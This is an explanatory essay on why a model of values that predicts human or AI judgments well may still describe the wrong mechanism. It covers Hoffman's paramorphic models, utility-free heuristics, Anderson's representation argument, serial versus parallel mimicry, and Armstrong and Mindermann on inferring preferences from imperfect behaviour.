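# When a model of values predicts judgments well but may describe the wrong mechanism

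## What is claimed when a model of values is said to fit?

A model of values is a formula or program that predicts which options a person or an AI system will choose, approve or condemn. Researchers have fitted such models to the judgments of psychologists, physicians and hiring managers, and more recently to the answers of language models. Such a model can predict accurately even when the person or system uses a different process from the one the formula suggests, because different processes can produce the same judgments.

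Suppose a respondent, human or AI, repeatedly chooses between two rescue plans. Each plan comes with two numbers: how many people it would save if it worked, and the chance that it works. Plan A would save 100 people and has a 90% chance of success. Plan B would save 200 and has a 40% chance. A researcher multiplies the two numbers, gets 90 for A and 80 for B, and predicts that the respondent will take the plan with the larger product. Over several hundred pairs the prediction is right 95% of the time. (The example and the figure are invented.)

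With that result in hand, the researcher might make any of three claims:

- **The prediction claim.** The formula will predict further choices of this kind.
- **The function claim.** The formula states what the respondent computes, namely the expected number of people saved.
- **The mechanism claim.** The respondent carries out the formula's steps: multiply the two numbers for one plan, do the same for the other, compare.

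Each claim is stronger than the one above it. A respondent who multiplies and compares is computing the expected number saved, and a respondent who computes that number will make choices the formula can predict. The reverse does not follow. A respondent might never multiply and instead follow a safety-first rule, choosing the plan with the better chance of success unless the two chances are within ten percentage points of each other, and in that case choosing the plan that saves more people. This respondent also chooses A over B. But if one plan has a 90% chance of saving 100 people and another has a 50% chance of saving 500, the rule selects the first plan, while the formula gives the second the higher score, 250 against 90. If the rule and the formula disagree on one pair in twenty, and the respondent always follows the rule, the formula predicts exactly 95% of the choices. The prediction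 claim is then true for similar sets of pairs, but the other two claims are false.

A *value* is something a respondent treats as making one outcome better than another, together with how much it counts. A *judgment* is the respondent's verdict on an option, whether a choice, a rating, an approval or a condemnation. Researchers can observe judgments but have to infer values. *Fit* is how closely a model's predictions match the observed judgments, and the 95% is a measure of it. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each option one number, so that the respondent prefers options with higher numbers; the product of people and probability is a utility function for rescue plans. A *heuristic* is a simple decision rule that uses part of the information and need not compute an overall score for each option. The safety-first rule is a heuristic because, for most pairs of plans, it ignores how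 many people each plan would save. The *mechanism* is the set of internal representations and steps that produce a judgment.

*Model mimicry* occurs when one model reproduces, exactly or nearly, the data that a different model generates. The product formula mimics the safety-first rule nearly and some other procedures exactly. For example, a respondent who adds the logarithms of the two numbers will always make the same choices as one who multiplies the numbers, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. *Identifiability* means that only one model, or one setting of its parameters (its adjustable numbers), is compatible with all the data that could be collected, including data the researcher has not collected. Choices between some pairs of plans would distinguish the product formula from the safety-first rule, even if the researcher has not asked about many of those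 pairs. But multiplying and adding logarithms lead to the same choice for every pair, so choices alone cannot identify which of the two a respondent does.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. A description at the *computational level* states what function the system computes and why that function suits its task. For the rescue plans, it would state that the respondent computes the expected number of people saved, which suits the task because choosing the plan with the higher expected number tends to save the most people over many emergencies. The *algorithmic level* concerns the representations and steps by which the system computes the function. Multiplying is one algorithm and adding logarithms is another. A third compares ratios. B would save twice as many people as A, but A is 2.25 times as likely to work,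 so the respondent chooses A. This algorithm gives the same choices without assigning a number to either plan. The *implementation level* concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as neurons in a person or chips in a computer.

The function claim belongs to Marr's computational level and the mechanism claim to his algorithmic level, though how much a good fit can establish at the computational level is disputed. The prediction claim belongs to none of Marr's levels because it concerns only what the respondent will do next.

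### Hoffman's paramorphic models

Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1950s, when some of them began to describe clinical diagnosis with regression equations. The researcher gives a judge many cases, each with scores on the same list of cues (the pieces of information available), and then looks for the weighted sum of the cues that best reproduces the judge's verdicts. With cues X₁ to Xₖ and weights A₁ to Aₖ, the predicted judgment is

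J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) showed how closely a weighted sum of cues could match a person's judgments. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, and the best weighted sum of those cues correlated .948 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judge's own reliability, measured by a second round of ratings several days later, was only .876. After Hoffman corrected for that inconsistency, the weighted sum left practically nothing unexplained. For a second judge, the correlation was .829, or .907 after the correction, which left about 18% of the variance unexplained.

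Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to how important they thought each had been. The second judge's points agreed closely with the weights in the equation. The first judge's points differed greatly from the weights on three of the nine cues, even though the equation predicted this judge almost perfectly. Two judges are too few for a general conclusion, but the case shows that an equation can fit very well while its weights differ from the judge's own report, and the fit does not show which is closer to the mechanism.

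The case of a counseling psychologist whom Hoffman called D shows the same difficulty more sharply. D judged how sociable people were from eight personality scores, and described looking for patterns. D said a high rating required two or three particular scores to be well above average, and some other scores mattered only in pairs, when both were extreme. Hoffman built a model from this description, with product terms for the pairs and extra emphasis on extreme scores. It correlated .88 with D's judgments, while a plain weighted sum of the scores reached .91. Hoffman wondered whether people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but added that such generalizations were perhaps reckless on a sample of one. D's account could also be broadly right and still predict slightly less well than the simpler equation, because a weighted sum tracks a pattern-based rule quite well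 if high scores on certain scales always push a rating up. Hoffman's formula was also only one way to translate D's description into mathematics.

Hoffman's paper makes a general argument that doesn't depend on data. Suppose the formula X + Y predicts a judge's verdicts with 95% accuracy. As long as X + Y is never negative, √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because the expression under the root is (X + Y)². The formulas describe different operations, but the verdicts give no reason to prefer one over the other. Hoffman wrote that even perfect prediction would not allow anyone to conclude that the mental process had been "discovered".

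The word *paramorphic* comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures, which optical tests can distinguish. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite when it forms by a change in aragonite's crystal structure. Hoffman thought a fitted equation was like the chemical formula in that it is accurate at its own level of description and useful for predicting the results of further tests, but does not describe the underlying structure.

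None of this troubled Hoffman, who held that models exist to predict and to yield testable consequences, and need not resemble anything actually happening inside the organism. That position is defensible for someone who claims only that a model predicts, and much practical work needs no more. *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a study in which 42 faculty members at Bowling Green State University assigned salaries to profiles of colleagues that did not show gender. The researchers fitted an equation to each person's assignments, applied the equations to 349 real faculty records, and found a modest sex bias in actual pay. The university adjusted some salaries as a result, without anyone needing to know how the 42 faculty members had reached their judgments.

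People can easily slide from saying that a model predicts choices to the stronger claim that it measures the worth of what was chosen. In the 1950s, researchers at Lackland Air Force Base wanted to assign personnel to jobs so as to maximize the payoff to the Air Force, but nobody could say what each person's payoff in each job was. Counselors were already making such assignments, so the researchers proposed fitting regression equations to the counselors' decisions and using the predictions as the missing payoffs. This method became known as "policy capturing". Tom Stewart, who preferred the name "judgment analysis", complained in a 1995 message that "we don't capture anything, we analyze judgment", according to the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022).

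Later researchers in this tradition have mostly shared Hoffman's caution about mechanism while arguing that the equations capture something real. Doherty and colleagues accept that the models are useful even if they do not match the mental operations of judgment step by step. Their best evidence that the weights mean something to the judges comes from 40 accounting students who each rated 160 hypothetical job offers with 19 attributes. Eleven of the students later returned and tried to pick out their own set of weights from all 40. Seven succeeded, where guessing would produce seven or more successes about twice in a billion tries. The result is impressive even with only eleven volunteers, and it supports the idea that the weights reflect what the students cared about. It is much weaker evidence about the steps they followed, because a student who cares mostly about salary and location could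 recognize that profile whether they had weighed all 19 attributes or had eliminated offers one attribute at a time.

Fit has also failed to distinguish those two possibilities in practice. Dhami and Harries (2001), in *Fast and frugal versus regression models of human judgement*, modeled physicians' judgments with both a regression equation and a heuristic in which other cues cannot make up for a low score on a decisive cue. The two models fitted equally well. Dhami and Harries thought the heuristic more psychologically plausible, which is a reason to prefer it that does not depend on fit. Gamboa (2023), in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, observes that psychologists now usually say only that people behave *as if* they used a linear model.

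### From good fit to mechanism

The inference from the prediction claim to the mechanism claim has a simple logical form. Let M be a mechanism and B the behavior it would produce.

1. If the mechanism were M, the behavior would be B.
2. The behavior is B.
3. Therefore, the mechanism is M.

Inferring from a model's good fit that it has the right mechanism is a fallacy called *affirming the consequent*. A model can fit well and still have the wrong mechanism, since different mechanisms may produce the same judgments. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that much research that uses neural networks as models of the brain implicitly commits this fallacy, and that any kind of modeling is open to it. They start from the assumption, which many papers seem to make, that if a model matches human data, then it does what humans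 do. That assumption would make the inference from fit to mechanism valid, but it is false, and Guest and Martin think researchers do not really believe it. Researchers can instead defend the converse, that if a model does what humans do, then it will match human data.

Guest and Martin argue that nobody believes the first version, citing how researchers react when a model fails. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. People don't make this mistake, so the network does not do what people do. Anyone who held the first version would have to conclude that the network does not match human data, even on ordinary photographs. Researchers instead still accept that it matches, and say that it needs different training or some added component. Guest and Martin find it inconsistent to rely on the conditional when a model succeeds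 and drop it when a model fails.

They illustrate the point with two clocks that have identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both show the time, but neither shows how the other works. Someone who concluded from the matching faces that the digital clock needs winding would be wrong.

One could object that this argument would also rule out ordinary scientific reasoning. Scientists constantly infer causes from observed effects, and this kind of inference, known as abduction or inference to the best explanation, has the same logical form as the fallacy. Guest and Martin agree that the form is the same, but answer that abduction works only when there are several good explanations to choose from. That seems right, and it means the question is how M compares with its rivals rather than whether M predicts B.

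Probability theory makes the comparison exact. For a mechanism M and a rival R,

P(M | B) / P(R | B) = [P(B | M) / P(B | R)] × [P(M) / P(R)]

The left side is the odds of M against R after seeing B, and the last term is the odds beforehand. The observation affects the odds only through the bracketed term, the likelihood ratio. If B is equally probable under M and R, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Gamboa likewise argues that a hypothesis about cognitive processing gains no plausibility from predicting a behavior that a competing hypothesis also predicts.

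In the rescue example, if a respondent who multiplies and one who follows the safety-first rule would each slip once in twenty choices, both choose plan A over plan B with probability .95. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a hundred more pairs on which the two rules agree would leave it at 1, however good the fit looked. The rules disagree when the choice is between a 90% chance of saving 100 people and a 50% chance of saving 500. The multiplier chooses the larger plan with probability .95, and the rule-follower chooses it with probability .05. If the respondent chooses the larger plan, the odds shift toward multiplying by a factor of 19. Three such choices, with independent slips, shift them by a factor of 6,859.

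So B is evidence for M to the extent that M makes B likely and the serious rivals make it unlikely. Three choices of the larger plan all but rule out the safety-first rule as stated, but they don't count against a heuristic on which the respondent takes the safer plan unless the other would save at least three times as many people. That heuristic also picks A over B and 500 people over 100. A researcher who had not thought of it would conclude that the respondent multiplies, when the choices only favor multiplication over the safety-first rule.

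Poor fit is more informative in one respect. If M would produce B and the respondent reliably does something else, then either M is not the mechanism or an assumption about slips or about how the respondent understood the question is wrong. A formula that predicted only half of the choices between two plans would do no better than a coin, and there would be no reason to think the respondent was carrying out its steps. A correct account of the mechanism must therefore fit well, but many incorrect accounts also do. When rival accounts predict all the same choices, as multiplying numbers and adding their logarithms do, B has to include something besides choices to distinguish them, such as how long each decision takes.

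## Can different mechanisms produce exactly the same choices?

A respondent who multiplies and one who adds logarithms make the same choices, but both give each rescue plan an overall score. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, proved that a respondent who never scores either plan can also make those choices. The procedures agree on every possible pair of plans, so no number of choices could reveal which one the respondent used.

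Let plan 1 have a probability p₁ of saving R₁ people, and plan 2 a probability p₂ of saving R₂. (Piantadosi and Hayden wrote about gambles with a reward R, but the arithmetic is the same.) A respondent who follows the *multiplication procedure* takes these steps:

1. Multiply p₁ by R₁.
2. Multiply p₂ by R₂.
3. Choose the plan with the larger product.

The *relative-difference rule* is a heuristic that looks at one attribute at a time, an attribute being a feature on which the options differ. The relative difference between two numbers is the gap between them divided by their average. A respondent who follows this rule takes these steps:

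1. Find the relative difference between the probabilities, |p₁ − p₂| / mean(p₁, p₂).
2. Find the relative difference between the numbers of people, |R₁ − R₂| / mean(R₁, R₂).
3. Pick the attribute with the larger relative difference.
4. Choose the plan that is better on that attribute, and ignore the other attribute.

To prove that the two agree, let P be the average of the two probabilities and p half the gap between them, so that p₁ = P + p and p₂ = P − p. In the same way, let R₁ = R + r and R₂ = R − r. P and R are positive, while p and r may be negative. The multiplication procedure leads to plan 1 when

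(P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r)

Multiplying out the brackets gives

PR + Pr + pR + pr > PR − Pr − pR + pr

The terms PR and pr appear on both sides and cancel, leaving

Pr + pR > −Pr − pR

Collecting the terms in p on the left and those in r on the right gives

2pR > −2rP

and dividing by PR gives

2p/P > −2r/R

The gap between the probabilities is 2p, so 2p/P is their relative difference. It is positive if plan 1 has the better chance and negative if plan 2 does. The same holds for 2r/R and the numbers of people.

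Suppose plan 1 has the better chance but would save fewer people. Then p is positive, r is negative, and both sides of the last line are positive. Plan 1 has the larger product exactly when the relative difference in probability is larger than the relative difference in people, which is also when the relative-difference rule leads to plan 1. If plan 1 has the worse chance but would save more people, both sides are negative, and plan 1 has the larger product exactly when the relative difference in people is the larger one, which is again when the rule leads to plan 1. If one plan is better on both attributes, or better on one and equal on the other, both procedures lead to it. If the plans trade off and their products tie, the relative differences also tie.

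Two pairs of plans show the procedures at work:

| | 0.6 chance of saving 100, or 0.5 of saving 150 | 0.9 chance of saving 100, or 0.5 of saving 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 60 and 75 | 90 and 75 |
| Relative difference in probability | 0.1 / 0.55 = 0.18 | 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 |
| Relative difference in people | 50 / 125 = 0.40 | 50 / 125 = 0.40 |
| Choice under both procedures | second plan | first plan |

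A respondent who follows the rule considers only the number of people for the pair on the left and only the chances for the pair on the right. The safety-first rule described earlier always starts with the chance of success, so a respondent's choices could distinguish it from multiplication. Choices can't distinguish the relative-difference rule from multiplication, because the respondent switches attributes at exactly the point where the order of the products reverses.

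The proof also holds if the respondent distorts the attributes before using them. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 model of risky choice, people transform both the amounts and the probabilities, and the rule then applies to the transformed numbers. The proof also covers delayed rewards. One common formula calculates a delayed reward's present worth by dividing it by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k is a measure of impatience. Piantadosi and Hayden treat 1/(1 + kD) as a separate attribute, a kind of "soonness". With k at 0.1 per day, $100 now has a soonness of 1 and $150 in ten days has a soonness of 0.5. The relative difference is 0.67 for soonness and 0.40 for money, so the respondent takes the $100. The formula predicts the same choice, since $150 in ten days is worth only $75 today.

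Piantadosi and Hayden think people probably don't use the relative-difference rule, at least not consistently, because there is evidence that people switch strategies depending on the situation. Their argument only requires that a mind could plausibly use the rule.

### From two attributes to many

Plans can differ in more than two ways, and for these Piantadosi and Hayden use a more general argument. Suppose the utility of an option x with n attributes has the form

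U(x) = g(f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ))

where each f turns one attribute into a number and g is any function that rises as its input rises. Because g is increasing, U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when

f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) > f₁(y₁) + … + fₙ(yₙ)

and moving everything to the left gives

[f₁(x₁) − f₁(y₁)] + … + [fₙ(xₙ) − fₙ(yₙ)] > 0

A respondent can therefore compare the two options attribute by attribute, add up the differences and check the sign of the total, without working out the utility of either option. A product of attributes fits this form if each f is a logarithm and g is the exponential function. For the pair of plans in the left-hand column above, the difference in log probability is +0.18 and the difference in the log number of people is −0.41. The total is negative, so the respondent chooses the second plan. For the pair on the right, the differences are +0.59 and −0.41. The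 total is positive, so the respondent chooses the first plan.

With only two attributes, adding the differences and going by the larger one produce the same choice, because the sum of two numbers has the sign of whichever is larger in size. With three attributes, the two methods can disagree. If the differences are +3, −2 and −2, the largest one favors the first option, but the sum favors the second. So with more than two attributes, letting one attribute decide does not always give the same choice as adding, and a respondent has to take all the differences into account to match it.

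Most of this comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which lays out the options as the rows of a table, with a column for each attribute. Someone who processes "horizontally" adds up each row and compares the totals, and someone who processes "vertically" compares the entries in each column and adds up the results. Piantadosi and Hayden added the outer function g, which allows utilities that multiply attributes together.

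Tversky's vertical model is also broader than the horizontal one, because the respondent applies a function φ to each difference before adding, so a small difference might count for little or nothing. If every φ is linear, meaning that doubling a difference doubles its contribution, then in Tversky's words "the two models (but not necessarily the processing strategies) coincide". Tversky proved that if some φ is not linear and the options have three or more attributes, the respondent's choices must be *intransitive* for some options A, B and C, meaning that the respondent prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C. No utility function can reproduce such a cycle.

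Adding up relative differences has this flaw. Take three plans that also differ in how many years of life each rescued person would gain:

| | Chance of success | People saved | Years gained by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.95 | 100 | 19 |
| Plan B | 0.5 | 200 | 19 |
| Plan C | 0.5 | 400 | 10 |

B beats A because the relative difference of 0.67 in people outweighs the 0.62 in probability. C beats B by the same margin, 0.67 in people against 0.62 in years. But A beats C, because the relative difference in people, 400 against 100, is only 1.2, less than twice the 0.67 for a doubling, while the differences against C in probability and years add up to 1.24. A respondent who multiplied all three attributes, or added differences in their logarithms, would choose C over B, B over A and C over A. So adding differences in logarithms produces the same choices as a utility function, while the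 very similar method of adding relative differences produces a cycle, which a utility function cannot.

Tversky looked for intransitive preferences in people's choices between gambles. The gambles ran in small steps from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, with the chances shown as sectors of a disc instead of numbers. Tversky expected some people to disregard small differences in probability and choose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent, but to choose the better chance when they were far apart. Of 18 Harvard undergraduates, eight showed this pattern in a first session and then compared every pair 20 times over five weeks. For five of the eight, Tversky could reject transitivity at the conventional level of significance. However, *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders these data along with those of more than 20 other studies and concludes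 that there is still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences.

### A different mechanism, or the same one rearranged?

In the additive case, the vertical procedure computes (a − c) + (b − d), which always equals the horizontal procedure's (a + b) − (c + d). Both procedures use the same functions f, so each attribute counts for as much in one as in the other. Both also need a common scale, because adding a difference in people to a difference in probability requires first deciding how much of one is worth how much of the other. Piantadosi and Hayden correctly stress that the respondent never computes the utility of a single option in the vertical procedure, but the total is still a difference in utility.

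The procedures do differ in their intermediate results. Someone who scores plans has a number for plan 1 before seeing plan 2 and can keep it to compare with a third plan later, while someone who compares column by column never gives either plan a score. For this reason, Tversky expected the layout of the information to matter. Voters will find it easier to score political candidates if they appear one at a time and each covers all the issues, and easier to compare them if the campaign goes issue by issue. Comparing also allows shortcuts. A buyer who thinks that one house's better location cancels out the other's better style can ignore both and ask only whether the extra space is worth the extra money.

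These seem good reasons to call them different mechanisms, provided that the respondent actually computes the intermediate numbers. In Marr's terms, they are two algorithms for the same function. The relative-difference rule for two attributes is a clearer case of a different mechanism than summing differences, because the respondent discards one attribute and never adds across attributes.

Padoa-Schioppa (2015), a neuroscientist who studies how the brain represents value, doubted that Piantadosi and Hayden's result applies widely. The commentary, published under the same title as their paper, gave the example of a choice between apple juice and orange juice. Probabilities can be compared by size, but flavors can't, so there is no relative difference to compute. On this view, the only way to compare the flavors is to work out what each is worth to the person choosing. In *Response* (2015),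 Piantadosi and Hayden answered that the person could have something like a lookup table that assigns each flavor a number. That number would be a value for one attribute and not for the whole option, which is consistent with their definition of utility as a single number for each option. But a table of how much someone likes each flavor is already a record of that person's values, so their account still relies on valuing even though it does without an overall score.

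Padoa-Schioppa's other example was a choice between lottery tickets, each with a price. The utility of a ticket is then p₁R₁ − C₁, where C₁ is the price, and this does not break down into a sum of separate functions of the attributes. Piantadosi and Hayden replied that rearranging still works. If C is the average price and c half the gap between the prices, ticket 1 has the higher utility when 2(pR + rP) > 2c, or

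p/P + r/R > c/(PR)

The left side adds up comparisons within attributes, as before. For the right side, the respondent must multiply the average probability by the average prize, which gives the expected winnings of an average ticket. That number belongs to neither ticket on offer, so it is not a utility by Piantadosi and Hayden's definition. This rule is a much less natural description than the original of what a person might do instead of estimating what tickets are worth.

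They acknowledge that their proof is also limited to choices between two options. With three, the simple form of the rule can fail, because the attribute that best separates one pair may not be the one that best separates another. They leave open whether utility models of such choices have an exact equivalent without utilities. However, a respondent could compare two options, then compare the winner with the next option, and so on. If every comparison agrees with the products, the final winner will be the option with the largest product.

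Noise is a bigger problem, because the proof assumes that the respondent carries out every step perfectly. If people make errors, their choices depend on which step the errors affect. Suppose a respondent who multiplies makes random errors in judging the gap between the products, just large enough that they choose the better plan 93% of the time when the products are 60 and 75. If the plans are reduced to 10 and 15 people and the chances stay at 0.6 and 0.5, the products are 6 and 7.5, and errors of the same size lower the figure to 56% (assuming the errors follow a normal curve). A respondent who makes the errors when comparing the relative differences would still choose the better plan 93% of the time, since those differences are still 0.18 and 0.40. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) describe a model of this kind, González-Vallejo's stochastic difference model, in which people integrate the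 relative differences on the various attributes.

So repeated choices could distinguish the two respondents, but only if the researcher already knew how their errors behave. A respondent who multiplies would also stay at 93% if their errors grew in proportion to the products. A researcher who sees no drop can therefore still hold that the respondent multiplies, and change the assumption about errors instead.

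### Anderson's argument about representations

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether a person who imagines a scene has something like a picture in mind or a set of propositions, meaning abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavior alone could not settle the matter. A theory of the representation predicts nothing until someone adds a theory of the processes that use it. In principle, he argued, a suitable change in the processes can always offset a change in the representation.

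The proof is short. Let a theory include an encoding step E that turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, a transformation T that works on the representation, and a decoding step D that turns the result into a response. The response to S is then D(T(E(S))). A rival theorist prefers a different kind of representation. Let f translate each representation in the original theory into one in the rival theory, with no two sharing a translation, so that f⁻¹ can translate back. The rival theorist now assumes these processes:

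- E\* encodes the stimulus as E does and translates the result, so E\* = f·E.
- T\* translates back, applies T and translates again, so T\* = f·T·f⁻¹.
- D\* translates back and applies D, so D\* = D·f⁻¹.

The rival theory then predicts the response

D·f⁻¹·f·T·f⁻¹·f·E(S) = D·T·E(S)

because each f⁻¹ undoes the f next to it. The two theories predict the same response to every stimulus.

The two respondents, one who multiplies and one who adds logarithms, are an example of this. Suppose the original theory says that the respondent represents the probability and the number of people as ordinary quantities, and that T multiplies them. Let f take logarithms. Then T\* undoes the logarithms, multiplies, and takes the logarithm of the product, which is equivalent to adding the logarithms. Anderson made the general point that the recipe f·T·f⁻¹ guarantees that a matching process exists, but there may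 be a much simpler way to carry it out.

Anderson extended the argument to response times, because the rival theory has the same sequence of steps and the theorist can assume that each step takes as long as its counterpart. His example was an experiment by Cooper and Shepard in which people decided whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. On an imagery theory, they turn a mental picture of the letter upright in small steps. On a propositional theory, they change the angle recorded in a description of the letter, in equally small steps. Anderson considered neither assumption more arbitrary than the other.

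Two critics thought this proved too little. One of them, Zenon Pylyshyn, was on the propositional side of the imagery debate, and Anderson had quoted him for the point that one must test a representation together with a process. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn held that the main evidence for choosing between programs with the same behavior is "relative complexity evidence", which concerns how much processing some inputs need compared with others. Anderson's recipe can match such evidence only if the rival theorist is free to set the speed of each step. To be sure of a match, the rival respondent may have to translate back, apply T and translate again in the time the original respondent needs for T alone. Pylyshyn answered that a theorist should not have that freedom, because the basic operations of a mind are fixed and claims about them need separate evidence.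 Someone who proposes that people add logarithms would have to show that people can also do so at the required speed in other tasks.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accepted that Anderson had proved a theorem but denied that it supported the conclusion. One of the five fallacies Hayes-Roth lists is the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of the rival theories. Real rival theories often differ in the information they leave out. If one respondent remembers a chance of success as a percentage and another only as "likely", "even" or "unlikely", no process that works on the labels can distinguish 52% from 54%. A few well-chosen pairs of plans would reveal this limit.

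Anderson's theorem excludes such cases because it requires the rival representation to preserve every distinction in the original. The theorem is therefore sound, but narrower than the claim that behavior can never reveal a representation. But a representation can also lose information without changing any choices. Someone who follows the relative-difference rule ends up with a single attribute and no record of the other, yet makes all the same choices as someone who multiplies.

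Anderson's argument leaves theories of the mind testable, because evidence that refutes a theory also refutes all its equivalents. Anderson also thought that simplicity and efficiency might show whether people have one kind of representation or several, though not what those representations are like. Decisive physiological evidence, Anderson thought, could in principle settle what they are like too.

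### Townsend's serial and parallel processes

Anderson assumed identical timing at each step. James Townsend and others found that identical timing can also arise between serial and parallel processing, which most people would consider opposites. In *serial* processing, a person finishes one item before starting the next. In *parallel* processing, the person works on all the items at once, though some may be finished before others.

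Suppose a respondent has to assess two rescue plans before choosing. In the serial version, the respondent assesses one plan, picked at random, and then the other. The time each assessment takes follows an exponential distribution with an average of 200 milliseconds, so an unfinished assessment is equally likely to finish in the next instant however long it has lasted. If assessments finish at a rate u (one per 200 milliseconds), the chance that one is still unfinished a time t after it starts is e^(−ut).

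In the parallel version, the respondent starts on both plans together and divides a fixed capacity between them, so that each progresses at the rate u/2. The chance that neither has finished after time t is

e^(−ut/2) × e^(−ut/2) = e^(−ut)

This is the same as the distribution of the first finishing time in the serial version. The two plans are again equally likely to finish first. The respondent then gives the whole capacity to the remaining plan, which finishes at the rate u, as in the serial version. The total time therefore has the same distribution for both respondents, with density u²te^(−ut) and an average of 400 milliseconds. Even someone who could see when each plan's assessment finished could not tell the two respondents apart.

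*Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) recounts a history that shows how easily researchers can miss this. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to search a short list in memory, and found that response times rose in a straight line with the number of items. He took this as evidence of a serial search, and could rule out one important class of parallel models, those in which extra items do not slow down work on the others. In such models the average time rises because the slowest of several items tends to take longer than the slowest of two, but each added item increases it by less. Sternberg could not rule out parallel processing with limited capacity. If the respondent above had three or four plans to assess, each plan would add 200 milliseconds in either version, which makes a straight line. Townsend showed in the early 1970s that serial and parallel models could mimic each other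 in this way, and Townsend (1976) and Vorberg (1977) proved theorems that extended the equivalence to wide classes of models.

In 1990, Townsend complained that many researchers still treated a straight line as a sign of serial processing. Some defended this as the simpler interpretation. Townsend replied that what seems simple often depends on the theorist, and that people soon accept an unchallenged convention as fact and begin to treat "as if serial" as "serial".

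Townsend argued more broadly that better experiments can often distinguish serial from parallel processing. One method is to vary the difficulty of each item independently. Suppose each plan takes 200 milliseconds to assess, or 300 if the text is hard to read. A serial respondent needs 400 milliseconds for two clear plans, 500 if one is hard to read and 600 if both are, so the delays add up. A parallel respondent who works on the plans independently, and waits for both, needs 200 milliseconds for two clear plans and 300 if one or both are hard to read. This test would not distinguish a serial respondent from one who divides a fixed capacity between the plans, because sharing effort between two jobs takes as long in total as doing them in turn. Townsend recommended using several methods together, because each rests on its own assumptions.

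## Can choices show what someone values apart from how they decide?

Two respondents who use different procedures, such as multiplying and comparing relative differences, can have the same values. But people with opposite values can make the same choices if they differ in how skillfully they pursue what they want. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. A researcher who assumes that the player is skilled will conclude that they want to lose. If the player is a beginner who wants to win, the researcher is wrong about both the skill and the values but still predicts the moves correctly.

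Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made the problem precise with three definitions:

- A *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number, according to how much the person values it.
- A *policy* π is the person's complete pattern of behavior, meaning the action they take in each situation.
- A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy. It covers everything about how the person pursues what they value, including skill, forgetfulness and bias.

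A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the researcher already knows the whole policy and can predict every move, so more observations would add nothing. Even then, every reward function is compatible with the policy, because some planner turns that reward function into exactly those moves. Here are five compatible pairs for the chess player:

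| Planner | Reward function | The player, on this description |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues a goal with ordinary human errors | Winning is good | Wants to win and plays badly |
| Ignores the reward function and always produces the observed moves | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed move in each position, 0 for any other | Wants to make exactly these moves |
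| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed move in each position, 0 for any other | Hates exactly these moves and always makes them |
| Reverses the reward function, then acts like the planner in the top row | Losing is good | Wants to lose, and does |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. The bottom row reverses both the planner and the values, which can be done to any pair. If the planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R), so every move stays the same.

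### Why the simplest pair may be the wrong one

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that the principle fails here:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can have a much shorter program than the policy has.
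2. Anyone who has the policy can build the degenerate pairs from it with a few extra lines of code. So these pairs are close to the shortest possible.
3. The intended pair, which matches ordinary human judgments about what the player wants and where they go wrong, needs additional information about which regularities in the behavior are mistakes. So it is probably longer.

If the shortest program for the player's moves took a million bits, and each conversion took 100 bits, no compatible pair could take fewer than 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs would take at most 1,000,100. (The figures are invented.)

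Armstrong and Mindermann offer the third step only as a conjecture. They base it partly on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to include the size of this effect for that person and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

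Even if the intended pair is very complicated, it could still be the shortest way to generate the behavior, provided people really do pursue goals by imperfect means. For example, "tries to win, looks two moves ahead and overlooks knights" may be a much shorter description of a chess player than any that leaves out the goal. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the intended one, because the shortest way to build them would be to start from it.

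That objection doesn't help with the reversed pair, which differs from the intended one by only two minus signs. A double negation in the laws of physics would be harmless because every prediction would stay the same. The predictions stay the same here too, but a friend who wants to help the player should offer lessons if the player wants to win but not if the player wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered complexity measures that count a program's running time, and found that these don't solve the problem either.

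### Do modest assumptions about rationality help?

People infer each other's values all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observing behavior. They hope that with a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards, the rest could be learned from data.

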